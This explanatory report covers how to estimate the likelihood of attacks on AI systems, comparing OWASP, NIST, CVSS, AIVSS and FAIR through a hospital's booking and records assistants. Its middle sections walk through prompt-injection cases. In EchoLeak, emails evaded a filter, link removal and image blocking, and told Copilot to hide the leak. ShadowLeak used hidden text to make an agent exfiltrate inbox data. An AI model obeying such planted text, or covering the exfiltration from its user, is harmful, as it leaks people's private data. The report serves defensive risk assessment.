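A gateway can be worth more to a thief than the model behind it, because it may hold keys for every AI provider a company uses. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from the cloud security company Wiz, describes how attackers went after those keys on decoys that Wiz ran. Some used a flaw in the gateway program LiteLLM that made it accept any access token, even the single letter "x". Others tried the program's default master key. Attackers who got in looked for the master key in the running program's memory, since no file on the disk contained it. They, or whoever wrote their tools, must have known LiteLLM's code well.

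Wiz also saw what it calls blind prompt injection. Attackers sent prompts to agent software, apparently telling the agent to run a command that would contact their server. They couldn't see the agent's output, but a connection to their server showed that the command had run. In successful sessions, they then installed a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, but inferred their likely form from the commands that followed. The same prompt wouldn't work against the booking assistant, which has no tool for running system commands.

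Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a further set of decoys. The first attempts to exploit a serious LiteLLM flaw came within five days of its disclosure on 10 April. Almost 600 followed over six weeks, from only eight addresses. One intruder used a decoy's model to power an AI agent that was attacking a French online shop. Another group used a decoy as a backup after running out of paid credits with its usual provider.

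All of this happened on servers with nothing to lose. Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins at real AI systems in August:

- At a LiteLLM gateway, attackers copied the keys held by the running program and used a stolen database login to collect more. They also gave themselves lasting access, installed mining software and removed rival miners.
- At a RAGFlow server, which retrieves documents for a model, they added hidden code that copied each new AI provider key as someone entered it. They installed no miner.
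- At a Kestra server, which runs automated workflows, they probably bypassed the login through a known flaw. They then created a workflow that ran their commands, searched neighbouring programs for passwords and installed a miner.

Microsoft thinks the attackers got in by exploiting server software reachable from the internet. They did not have to trick a language model in any of the three cases.

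### From contacts to a likelihood

Vectoral found that about 33 addresses tried jailbreaks on 14 decoys in four weeks, or roughly 31 per server per year. This is the rate for servers designed to look unprotected. The rate for a well-built public chatbot, such as a hospital's booking assistant, could be much higher or much lower.

The booking assistant's figure could be lower than the decoys' because the decoys' visitors were mostly looking for free computing and keys, and the assistant's web page gives them no list of models, no settings to change and no direct connection to the model server. It could be higher because a bare model server has few rules to break, so visitors have less reason to try a jailbreak there than on a chatbot that refuses their requests. Decoys also have no patients, so their counts leave out the attacker who may matter most, a violent ex-partner who wants to know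 the time of a patient's appointment.

The counts also don't measure harm. Microsoft's account shows that real companies lost keys and computing power, but three cases can't give a rate without the total number of gateways. The decoy studies can't easily be combined either, because Vectoral counts requests, Pillar Security counts sessions and Zenity counts attack attempts. Vectoral saw hundreds of thousands of attacks if version checks are included, but about 7,700 if only jailbreaks and attempts to extract instructions are.

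The honeypots do provide a good measure of how quickly someone finds an open server. The five hours is the time until the first malicious request at any of the 14 decoys, so a single server might go longer without one. But if the 700 or more daily visitors were spread evenly, each decoy had at least 50 a day. A hospital that leaves an AI server open without a login should therefore assume that someone will find it within a day or so.

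If there is a 2% chance per year that the hospital exposes its gateway by mistake for more than a few days, there is also roughly a 2% chance that strangers find it that way. Almost all the uncertainty is in how likely the hospital is to make that mistake. For ordinary attacks on the booking assistant, the hospital has to count the conversations in its own logs in which someone tries to obtain another person's booking.

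### The argument from internal use

Suppose the security officer writes next to the records assistant, "It is internal, so an attack is unlikely." This is correct for nearly all the traffic in the honeypot logs. A scanner that meets a working login page can't list the models, try the sheep riddle or use the hospital's computing for free. A login can therefore reduce hundreds of thousands of contacts of this kind to almost no attempts.

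A login also makes users traceable, which must put some people off. But this works only if the hospital keeps a record of their searches and someone reads it. In a survey of Irish public bodies, NCSC-IE found that few had any monitoring specific to AI.

However, to judge an attack unlikely because the system is internal, the officer has to assume that only staff can reach the assistant, that staff are few and trustworthy, and that the boundary around the system is secure.

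### Only staff can reach it

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) shows that outsiders can attack an internal system. Only an organisation's logged-in users could query Copilot, but an attacker with no login or other inside access could exploit the flaw by emailing an employee (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Copilot could read everything that employee could.

Researchers at the company Aim Security, who found the flaw, had to overcome four obstacles:

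1. A filter looked for instructions aimed at Copilot, so they worded the email as a request to its human recipient.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format that puts the address at the end of the text.
3. The user would still have had to click the link, so they used an image instead, which the chat window loaded by itself.
4. The browser blocked images from unapproved websites, so they sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams address that would fetch outside pages.

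The image's address contained the stolen data. The email also told Copilot not to mention it in the answer, so the user would have seen at most something like a broken image.

The four obstacles protect Copilot less than their number suggests, because anyone with a subscription can work on them one by one, then send the finished email to other customers. Reddy and Gujral put the number of businesses using Copilot at more than 10,000 by mid-2024. An outsider can't practise this way on an assistant that the hospital built for itself, which probably makes each attempt less likely to work, but fewer defenders will have tested that assistant.

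*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw similar to EchoLeak that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. The attack used hidden text in an email to instruct the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from the AI service rather than the user's computer, so the user's employer might have found no trace of it in its own logs.

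The officer's first premise is therefore false for any internal assistant that reads outside email. This doesn't make an attack likely. Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and neither company made it public until June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, and ShadowLeak has no known victims either. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but neither score measures the likelihood of an attack. The hospital should still include planted emails in its estimate.

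### Staff are few and trustworthy

An internal AI system may have few users at a small clinic, but it can have many at a large firm. Lilli, an internal AI tool at the consulting firm McKinsey, serves more than 43,000 employees, according to the AI Incident Database. If one employee in 10,000 deliberately misused such a tool each year, a hospital with 3,000 staff would expect about one case every three years, while a firm of McKinsey's size would expect more than four cases every year.

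Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, has the broadest current figures on trustworthiness. Insiders were behind 12% of these breaches, down from 18% a year earlier. Of these insiders, 75% were ordinary users and 19% were system administrators. In healthcare, insiders accounted for 19% of breaches.

Most of these insiders probably weren't attackers. Verizon's insider figure includes honest mistakes, and across all industries Verizon classes 8% of breaches as errors and only 3% as misuse of privileges. Becker's Hospital Review's *Staff mistakes plague healthcare cybersecurity* lists the most common errors in hospitals as sending data to the wrong person, losing a device, and misconfiguration, such as exposing a data store to the internet. Quoting 19% as the share of hospital breaches in which staff deliberately acted against their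 employer overstates that share several times over.

The percentages are also insiders' share of known breaches, not the chance that an insider causes one at a given hospital. That share could have fallen from 18% to 12% without any drop in insider cases if outsiders' attacks became more frequent. The figures cover every kind of computer system, and the portion involving AI assistants is unknown.

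Breach reports may miss staff who look up a neighbour or a former partner out of curiosity. Verizon attributes 99% of healthcare breaches to financial motives, so curiosity can explain very few of the breaches it counts. It seems more plausible that hospitals seldom notice these staff, or deal with them quietly when they do, though such staff could also be extremely rare. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form, in which most staff are honest and the hospital has to estimate the number of exceptions from its own disciplinary cases.

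### The boundary holds

A login identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may be using it. An attacker with a doctor's password can ask the records assistant anything the doctor can, and the queries will be logged under the doctor's name. The hospital may then spend days investigating the wrong person.

Verizon found that attackers first got in by abusing login credentials in 13% of breaches, excluding errors and misuse by insiders. In healthcare the figure was 11%. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, makes a stolen password much less useful. Yet Verizon reports that in one dataset, 37% of organisations had an administrator account at a cloud provider without this protection.

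Software flaws have overtaken stolen logins as the most common way in. Attackers exploited a flaw to get into 31% of the organisations in the same comparison, and 20% in healthcare. The median time to fix critical flaws completely was 43 days. In Zenity's study, attackers began targeting the LiteLLM flaw within five days of its announcement. These figures come from different software, but they suggest that a hospital with a gateway open to the internet and an ordinary update schedule could be vulnerable for more than a month after a flaw is announced.

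Companies sometimes expose internal systems to the internet by mistake. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent from the security company CodeWall tested McKinsey's internal AI platform, Lilli, without a login. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent found 22 endpoints that didn't require one. It then got into the database using SQL injection, an old attack that submits database commands as input. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (2026), CodeWall told McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the endpoints the next day.

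McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. CodeWall sells this kind of test and McKinsey has clients to reassure, but their accounts are compatible, since someone can gain access to a database without opening the confidential parts. The important fact for the officer's argument is that strangers could reach parts of an assistant meant only for employees, at a company with far more money for security than most hospitals.

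Wharton describes another case, in which a researcher found databases left open by a configuration error. The databases included audio recordings, and the exposure was worse because the company logged every interaction. This is a problem for a hospital that wants complete logs to detect attacks, because the records assistant's logs will also contain patient data. Those logs need at least as much protection as the assistant.

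Staff can also move data from internal systems to public ones themselves. Verizon reports that 67% of people using AI services on company devices did so through accounts that didn't belong to the company. A doctor who finds the records assistant too slow might paste a referral letter into a personal chatbot account, where none of the hospital's controls apply. That isn't an attack, but it means a very restrictive internal assistant could lead staff to put some patient data into public systems.

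The argument from internal use therefore supports only the claim that few strangers will type attacks into the records assistant. The hospital still has to estimate planted emails, misuse by staff, stolen accounts and exposed servers separately. Their total may be lower than the figure for the booking assistant, so the officer's conclusion could be right, but writing "internal" in the risk register isn't enough to establish it.

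### Public or internal, narrow or wide

How much it matters whether a system is public or internal depends on what the system can access. Staff have little reason to misuse an internal assistant that only answers questions about parking permits, and an outsider would gain almost nothing by planting an email for it to read. The server is still an attractive target because of its computing power and keys. A public assistant that can open full patient records gives criminals much more reason to attack it, and they can send it messages from anywhere and keep trying.

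The records assistant is the hardest to place because both people with logins and outsiders who plant text can attack it. Breaches through valid accounts happen every year, while the planted-text attacks EchoLeak and ShadowLeak have no known victims, which is a reason to prioritize login misuse for now. The hospital should prioritize planted text instead if it starts finding emails with hidden instructions in its mail logs.

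| | Narrow access scope | Wide access scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | *Example:* the booking assistant. *Attacker:* someone with a personal reason, among many visitors who are only curious. *Route:* typing to it. *First question:* can a stranger get or change another person's booking just by asking? | *Example:* a booking assistant that can also open patient records. *Attacker:* criminals who want data to sell. *Route:* typing to it, as often as they like. *First question:* why does a system that strangers can use need this access? |
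| **Internal** | *Example:* an assistant for questions about parking permits. *Attacker:* people scanning for free computing and keys. *Route:* a server or gateway left open by mistake. *First question:* does anything answer when someone tries the server's address from outside the hospital? | *Example:* the records assistant. *Attacker:* someone using a valid login, their own or stolen, followed by outsiders who plant text. *Route:* ordinary questions, or an email it reads. *First question:* how many patients' records can one login retrieve through it? |

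## Likelihood scores: OWASP, NIST, CVSS and AIVSS

Few organisations have the counts and test results needed to estimate a probability, so most fill in a form. The assessor answers questions about the attackers and the system, and the form converts the answers into a likelihood score, a number or label that ranks threats. The score is not a probability, so 7 out of 10 doesn't mean a 70% chance, and a threat that scores 6 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one that scores 3.

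### OWASP's eight factors

OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology has eight likelihood factors, four describing the attackers and four describing the weakness they exploit. The assessor scores each factor by picking from a list of options, then averages the scores. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or above is high. The table shows one score for the booking assistant and two for the records assistant, one for an attack by staff and one for an attack through an outsider's email.

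| Factor | Options and points | Booking | Records, by staff | Records, by email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level | None 1, some 3, advanced user 5, networks and programming 6, security testing 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Motive | Little or no reward 1, possible reward 4, high reward 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Opportunity | Needs full access or expensive resources 0, special access 4, some access 7, no access 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
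| Size of group | Developers or administrators 2, intranet users 4, partners 5, logged-in users 6, anyone online 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible 1, difficult 3, easy 7, automated tools exist 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical 1, difficult 3, easy 5, automated tools exist 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Awareness | Unknown 1, hidden 4, obvious 6, public knowledge 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
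| Intrusion detection | Active detection 1, logged and reviewed 3, logged only 8, not logged 9 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Average** | | **7.125 (high)** | **3.5 (medium)** | **7.0 (high)** |

For the booking assistant, the attackers are visitors to the website. OWASP tells assessors to rate the worst case, so the skill score is for a visitor who can program. One possible reward is a stranger's appointment, which matters a lot to a violent ex-partner but not to almost anyone else. Anyone online can try without an account. The weakness is easy to find because the assistant answers at once, and easy to exploit because a guessed reference number may be enough. Prompt injection is public knowledge, and the hospital keeps logs that nobody reads.

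The staff scores assume that the assistant refuses questions about patients on other wards, so a curious employee has to find a way around the restriction. This takes some technical skill and a hospital login, and the possible reward is small. The workaround is hard to find and use, and few colleagues know it exists. The log records the staff's questions by name, and someone reviews them.

The outsider who sends an email can program and wants records to sell, which is a high reward. They need no access, and anyone online can send an email. Discovery is difficult because the sender can't see the assistant or its answers. Exploitation is difficult because most planted instructions don't work on current models, although another assessor could defend a score of 9 because tools that write injections exist. The technique is public knowledge. The hospital stores its incoming mail, but nobody checks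 which emails the assistant has read.

The records assistant's likelihood is therefore medium or high depending on which route the assessor considers. Both routes get the same points for discovery and exploitation, so the difference comes from the other factors. Opportunity and size account for 10 of the 28 points between the two totals. For the email route, these two factors measure nearly the same thing, which is that anyone can email a hospital. An assessor who considered only logged-in users would have reported a medium likelihood.

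The worst-case rule would make 7.0 the official score, but this doesn't show that email attacks are more frequent. OWASP notes that an insider may be a much more likely attacker than an anonymous outsider, but its size factor gives insiders a low score because there are few of them. If the assistant had no ward restriction and nobody read the logs, discovery would rise to 7, exploitation to 5, awareness to 6 and detection to 8, but the staff score would rise only to 5.125, which is still medium.

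Insider attacks score even lower on another scale. In their earlier ratings of a healthcare system, Nagaraja and Bahsi rated likelihood from 1 to 5 and defined 1, or "rare", as extremely unlikely and requiring insider access or rare conditions. A nurse who looks up a neighbour's records needs insider access, so anyone applying the definition literally would have to give the lowest score to something that any of several thousand employees could easily do.

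The worst-case rule also tends to mix the traits of different attackers in one score. The email score combines the skill of someone who can write an injection, the motive of a data thief and the size of the entire internet population. OWASP asks assessors to keep the same group in mind throughout, but its size factor has no option for a narrower group of internet users, such as those who can program and want to sell medical records.

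### What an average hides

Suppose an attack is only theoretical, which earns 1 point for ease of exploit, and scores 9 on the other seven factors. The average is (1 + 7 × 9) ÷ 8 = 8, which counts as a high likelihood on the form even though nobody can carry out the attack. Averaging allows the seven factors that describe how much people would like to attack, and how easily they could get away with it, to outweigh the one that stops them.

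The hospital would run into this problem as soon as it improved its defences. If it removed every way for the records assistant to send data out, theft by email would become impossible. The closest change available on the form is to move ease of exploit from "difficult" to "theoretical", which lowers the score from 7.0 to 6.75. That is still high, and a manager who judged the project by its effect on the score would conclude that the money had been wasted.

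OWASP allows assessors to add factors, change the points and give some factors more weight. Weights don't help much here. If all the other factors scored 9, ease of exploit would need more than three-quarters of the total weight for a "theoretical" attack to be rated low, which would leave the other seven factors with little influence. It works better to add a separate rule that the likelihood is low if any necessary step is impossible, whatever the average.

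OWASP also describes an informal version without averaging, in which the assessor thinks through the factors and identifies the few that control the result. It considers this good enough in many environments. For the records assistant, those factors would be who can get text to it and whether data can get out. The formal version is for people who have to defend or repeat their ratings, but its decimals overstate its precision. OWASP's worked example averages eight scores to get 4.375, but four of them don't match any listed option, such as a 2 for motive when the choices are 1, 4 and 9.

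OWASP says the best way for assessors to find the right numbers is to adjust the points until the results match the ratings of a team of experts. Scores adjusted this way can't serve as independent evidence that the experts are right.

### NIST's two steps

In NIST's older guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, the assessor first rates the likelihood of an attack and then the likelihood of harm from it, as in the example of the flooded website. Each rating is one of five labels from "very low" to "very high", and a table, rather than an average, combines the two into an overall likelihood. Separating the steps is an improvement, because many willing attackers no longer give a high likelihood to an attack that can't cause harm.

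The table can rate a loss as more likely than the attack that causes it. The FAIR Institute, which promotes a different method, points out that a moderate likelihood of attack and a very high likelihood of harm combine to give a high overall likelihood.

NIST's guide also assigns the labels ranges on a scale from 0 to 100: "moderate" covers 21 to 79 and "high" covers 80 to 95. Suppose the hospital estimates a 30% chance that anyone attacks the records assistant by email this year, and thinks such an attack would almost certainly succeed. The chance of theft by this route is then at most 30%, but its label in the table is "high", which starts at 80.

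The FAIR Institute fixes this by multiplying the endpoints of the two ranges and rating the overall likelihood by where the midpoint falls. "Moderate" times "very high" (96 to 100) gives a range from about 20% to 79%, with a midpoint near 50%, which is moderate. A moderate chance of attack with a very low chance of harm comes out as very low, whereas NIST's table rates it low. Two "high" ratings give a range of 64% to 90%, and its midpoint of 77% is only moderate. The result is lower than either rating because the attack must both happen and cause harm.

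NIST explains in a footnote to its guide that "likelihood" there means a "likelihood score", not likelihood in the strict sense. Assessors assign the score from evidence, experience and expert judgement. If "high" is only a position in a ranking, the laws of probability don't apply to it.

The FAIR Institute anticipated this reply and rejected it. Estimates of probability also rest on evidence, experience and judgement, so these don't distinguish a score from a probability. A scale from 0 to 100 looks very much like a scale of probabilities. Whatever the numbers are called, a loss can't be more likely than the attack it depends on. NIST could answer this objection only if "moderate" meant one thing for the attack and another for the result, and assessors would then need to know the second meaning and be able to explain it to their managers.

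The FAIR Institute's arithmetic is correct and anyone can check it, although the institute has an interest in finding fault with a competitor. Given the footnote, a more modest use of the table is still defensible. A hospital that scores twenty threats with it, and uses the result only to decide which to discuss first, may still get a sensible order. The hospital would be wrong to compare the label for a loss with the label for the attack, or to tell its board that "high" means at least 80%.

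### CVSS and how easy an attack is

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and security teams everywhere use it to decide what to fix first. Its base score combines impact with exploitability, which is how easy the flaw is to use. Exploitability looks like a ready-made measure of likelihood. In version 3.1, which is still common although version 4.0 exists, it depends on four metrics:

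| Metric | Options and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker has to be) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.22 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (by someone other than the attacker) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The formula multiplies them:

> exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

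The privilege weights in the table apply to attacks whose effects stay within the system that has the flaw. The easiest attack scores 3.89. Because the formula multiplies the weights, one difficult requirement lowers the score more than it would in an average.

A stranger who types to the booking assistant works over the network and needs no privileges or help from anyone. If the attack is also simple, it gets the full 3.89. A nurse who misuses the records assistant needs a login, which replaces one 0.85 with 0.62 and gives 2.84. An outsider who emails the records assistant needs no login but has to wait for a doctor to ask a question, which replaces a different 0.85 with 0.62 and also gives 2.84. The two attacks therefore get the same CVSS score, although the email attack scored twice as high as the staff attack on the OWASP form.

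CVSS leaves out how many people might attack and what they would gain. A flaw in a hospital's patient database gets the same exploitability score as the same flaw in a quiz about dog breeds. The score can help an assessor estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it contains almost no information about how many attempts to expect.

### Whether the scores distinguish attacks on language models

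Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether CVSS and three other systems, including OWASP's, are useful for ranking attacks on language models. They collected 56 published attacks, eight for each of seven types, such as prompt injection, jailbreaks and theft of training data. They had three AI models score every attack, reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged the scores. They found that each factor's scores varied minimally from attack to attack, particularly for factors with a short fixed list of answers, as in CVSS.

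All 32 jailbreaks, prompt injections and evasion attacks (inputs worded to mislead a classifier) have the attack vector "network", and 29 of them need no privileges. These metrics separate flaws that anyone can reach from flaws that require physical access to the machine. Nearly everyone reaches a language model by sending it text, so the ratings are almost always the same. The eight prompt injections have only three different exploitability values.

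The complete CVSS scores of the eight prompt injections range from 5.9 to 9.3. Some of this spread comes from differences in impact, which an assessor has to ignore when estimating likelihood.

The study's scores also need some caution. Averaging three models' answers reduces variation, which favours the researchers' hypothesis. But when GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP ratings, the researchers asked it for distinct ones and it changed several numbers, which works against the hypothesis. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also list at least one CVSS score that doesn't follow from its ratings, giving 5.4 to a jailbreak that the official formula scores at 3.7. Their version of the OWASP form repeats the confusion behind the edit war, because it describes the skill factor as the expertise an attack needs but still raises the score for more skill.

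The simplest part of the result still holds. A hospital that ranks its language model threats by CVSS exploitability will get many ties, as anyone can confirm by filling in the four metrics for a few attacks on a chatbot.

### The same threats under two systems

If two scoring systems both measure likelihood, they should rank threats in roughly the same order. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) lets us check this for the OWASP method and CVSS 3.1. It reviews 198 publications, lists 52 threats to systems built on language models, and rates each threat by both methods, using the same imagined attack.

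OWASP's method usually gave threats a higher severity label than CVSS did. It rated six threats as critical, while CVSS rated none. Part of the difference comes from the score cutoffs each system uses for its labels, so the likelihood components are more informative than the labels.

The OWASP and CVSS scores differ most clearly for reverse engineering a model that runs on the user's own device. This threat has the highest OWASP likelihood of all 52, at 7.3 out of 9, but one of the lowest CVSS exploitability scores, at 0.4 out of 3.9. Moia and colleagues gave it the maximum OWASP scores for attacker skill, motive and lack of detection, so its average is high even though they rated the attack as difficult. CVSS leaves out those three factors. It includes the need for physical access to the device, which lowers the score sharply because CVSS multiplies its factors. A company that puts its models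 on customers' phones would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which method it used.

Another problem is that the final OWASP labels can rank a threat below one with a lower product of likelihood and impact. The method converts each average to low, medium or high, then looks up the pair in a grid. One attack, in which hidden text makes a model produce useless answers, averages 5.8 for both likelihood and impact. Both count as medium, so the threat is rated medium. One of the data-theft threats averages 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact, which the grid rates as high. Yet the product is 33.1 for the medium threat and 24.4 for the high one. The first threat gets the lower label because both its averages fall just below the cut-off for high.

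Moia and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect their own interpretations. They also assumed in each case that the system had a weakness the attacker could exploit, so a hospital would need to check whether its own system has such a weakness before using their likelihoods.

They note that CVSS has nowhere to record how many people have access to a model and could misuse it, a gap that matters for the supplier route. An insider threat gets the same score whether a company runs its model on its own servers or on someone else's, even though in the second case the supplier's staff also have access.

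### Scoring whole attack paths

In March 2026, Nagaraja and Bahsi, who also produced the earlier healthcare ratings, proposed a way to avoid the ties. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), they argue that CVSS fails to separate these attacks because people score each one in isolation. They use CVSS to score each step of an attack path and then combine the steps.

The paths come from an attack-defence tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top. Below it are the ways to reach the goal, then the steps each way requires, with defences attached to the steps they obstruct. For an assistant that answers patients' and clinicians' questions, Nagaraja and Bahsi drew three trees, for interfering with treatment, leaking health records and blocking access to them. Each step gets the exploitability of a comparable published software flaw. Three rules combine the scores:

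- At an OR node, where any one option is enough, the result is the highest score, because the attacker takes the easiest option.
- At an AND node, where the attacker needs everything, the result is the lowest score, because the hardest step decides.
- At a sequence node, where the steps have to happen in order, the result is also the lowest score.

Impact enters only once, at the goal. This prevents a harm that several steps share from inflating the score.

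In their example, an attacker wants to alter medical advice by prompt injection. The attacker first needs control over what reaches the model, which can come from a stolen login (scored 2.84), a hijacked computer (3.89), a malicious user (2.84), a stolen key (2.07) or an intercepted connection (2.22). Under the OR rule, this step takes the highest of these scores, 3.89. Writing the injection also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. With impact added, the result is 7.5 out of 10.

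So far the trees still leave most paths tied, with 13 of the 15 paths without defences scoring exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi say the scores cluster because they chose remotely reachable attacks that each do one kind of serious harm. They consider the absolute score less important than how it changes when someone adds a defence. The table shows these changes for the prompt injection path, with costs on a scale from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

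| Defences | Path exploitability | Score with impact | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers only | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Obstruct all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Filter and separate the text the model reads | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Obstruct all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting only the computers helps little because the attacker can steal a login instead. Obstructing every way in works best, and adding human approval doesn't lower the score further. For attacks on the orchestrator, however, controls on which tasks it may run, and in what order, do as well on their own (1.62) as obstructing every way in. A hospital therefore can't assume that the best defence for one attack path is also the best for another.

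This is the most useful of the scoring methods here for choosing defences, because it requires the assessor to write down what an attacker has to do. If the records assistant has no way to send data out, the theft path is missing a step and the assessor can delete that path, whereas the same restriction barely changed the OWASP average.

The rules are less convincing as a measure of likelihood. Two independent obstacles stop more attacks than either does alone, but taking the lowest score counts only one of them, which is why human approval appears worthless in the table. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as an advantage because it discourages adding a second control for the same reduction, but a doctor who stops half of the bad recommendations has halved the harm. The OR rule understates likelihood because it counts only the best way in. An attacker who tries five independent ways in, each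 with a 10% chance of success, has a 41% chance that at least one works.

Another rule can make a system look safer when an attacker gains a new way in. The method treats the next step as having low complexity only if most of the ways in have low complexity, so a tie makes the next step complex. Suppose a path has one easy way in and scores 3.89. If someone then discovers a second, harder way in, the tie lowers the score to 2.22.

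The method also doesn't lower the exploitability score for monitoring. Logs and alerts don't make a single successful attack any harder, so Nagaraja and Bahsi treat them as a separate benefit. That is reasonable for a single attempt, but less so for an attacker who has to keep trying and may be caught.

### AIVSS and the extra danger of agents

CVSS also has no metric for what makes an AI agent different from other software. AIVSS, a scoring system from a separate OWASP project, tries to supply one. Its 2025 draft, version 0.5, starts with the CVSS base score and adds ten factors, such as how far the agent acts without approval, which tools it controls and whether it keeps a memory between sessions. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so the total can reach 10. The formula is:

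> AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + total of the agent factors) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

Suppose a flaw in the records assistant has a CVSS base score of 7.5, the agent factors add up to 5, and the multiplier is 1. The AIVSS score is then 6.25, which is lower than the CVSS score. Under this formula, the agent factors raise the score only if their total is above the base score, so a serious flaw in a fairly simple agent scores lower than the same flaw in a program with no AI. The project has since reached version 0.8, so anyone comparing scores needs to check that they come from the same version.

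AIVSS measures severity. Its CVSS base score already includes impact, and several of its agent factors affect both likelihood and impact. For example, an agent that sends email without approval is more likely to complete a theft and can send out more records before anyone notices. Using the AIVSS score as a likelihood would therefore count impact twice.

The separate answers are more useful to the hospital than the total. The chance that a manipulated model leads to stolen records depends partly on whether the records assistant needs approval to send an email and which addresses its email tool accepts. An assessor can use those answers to estimate that chance without averaging them.

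## Turning the factors into a probability

An assessor can use the judgements about the attackers and the system that go into a likelihood score to estimate the probability of an attack within a given period. The hospital can then see whether to expect a theft of patient data within a year or within a century, which it can't do from a score of 7 out of 9. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method for combining these judgements.

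### How FAIR divides likelihood

The Open Group, a consortium that publishes technology standards, maintains an open version of FAIR. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines risk as the probable frequency and probable size of future loss. It gets the frequency in two steps:

> attempts per year = contacts per year × probability of action
>
> losses per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt causes a loss

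A contact happens whenever a possible attacker reaches the system. Contact can be random, as when a scanner tries every address, regular, as when a nurse uses the records assistant every day, or intentional, as when an ex-partner looks for the booking page. The probability of action is the chance that someone in contact goes on to attack, and this chance depends on their motive. If the booking assistant has 50,000 conversations a year and someone tries to make it break its rules in 1% of them, it faces 500 attempts a year.

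FAIR defines "vulnerability", the chance that an attempt causes a loss, as the probability that the attacker's capability exceeds the system's resistance. Capability and resistance are both percentiles, so a system with resistance at the 95th percentile withstands all but the most capable 5% of attackers. Typical attackers therefore succeed 5% of the time, and a more skilled group succeeds more often. The Open Group warns that assuming the most capable attacker will turn up, as OWASP's worst-case rule does, confuses what is possible with what is probable.

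Percentiles suit passwords better than language models. A language model's output is partly random, so no fixed level of skill separates success from failure. FAIR lets assessors skip the percentiles and directly estimate the fraction of attempts that cause a loss. It also lets them skip estimating contacts if they can count attempts in the logs.

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) calls FAIR "ideal" for AI security scenarios such as adversarial machine learning, in which attackers manipulate a model through its data or inputs. This slightly overstates the fit, because FAIR has one step between the attempt and the loss, while the records assistant needs two: the attack must succeed against the model, and the data must then get out. An assessor who enters a published attack success rate as the vulnerability leaves out the second step.

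FAIR also doesn't count a theft as a loss until someone detects it. This makes sense for a company adding up its costs, because people can't sue over a breach they don't know about. But a theft can harm the patient even if the hospital never notices it, so the hospital should include undetected thefts in its estimate.

### The two assistants in numbers

All the numbers in this table are invented. An attempt on the booking assistant succeeds if the assistant breaks its operator's rules, and an attempt on the records assistant succeeds if that assistant follows a planted instruction.

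| | Booking assistant | Records assistant, by email | Records assistant without its email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a success reaches the harm | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Expected harmful events per year | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Probability of at least one in a year | about 5% | about 26% | about 1.5% |

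The booking assistant faces fifty times as many attempts as the other assistant, but the expected number of thefts is only a sixth as high. Most successful attempts only produce something like a rude poem, and one in 200 reaches someone else's booking. The two assistants had nearly the same score on the OWASP form.

Removing the email tool divides the records assistant's probability by about 17, whereas it barely changed the OWASP average. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of ratio to measure how effective a defence is, dividing the probability of a catastrophe without the defence by the probability with it, so a useless defence scores 1.

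The 60% figure combines two kinds of exit for the data. Suppose the email tool would let the data out 59% of the time, and the remaining exits, such as an image link in the chat window, would do so 3% of the time. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.41 × 0.97, or about 60%. Without the email tool, the chance falls to 3%.

The 1.5% covers only theft by planted email. To estimate the probability that anyone wrongly obtains a record through this assistant, the hospital has to add the expected events from every route and then convert the total to a probability. Suppose misuse by staff contributes another 0.2 events a year. The total is then 0.5 with the email tool and 0.215 without it, which gives yearly probabilities of about 39% and 19%. Removing the tool is still worth doing, but it only halves the overall probability, a much smaller reduction than the seventeenfold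 one for planted email alone.

### The formula for a yearly probability

The last row of the table comes from this formula, in which *e* is about 2.718:

> probability of at least one event = 1 − e^(−expected events)

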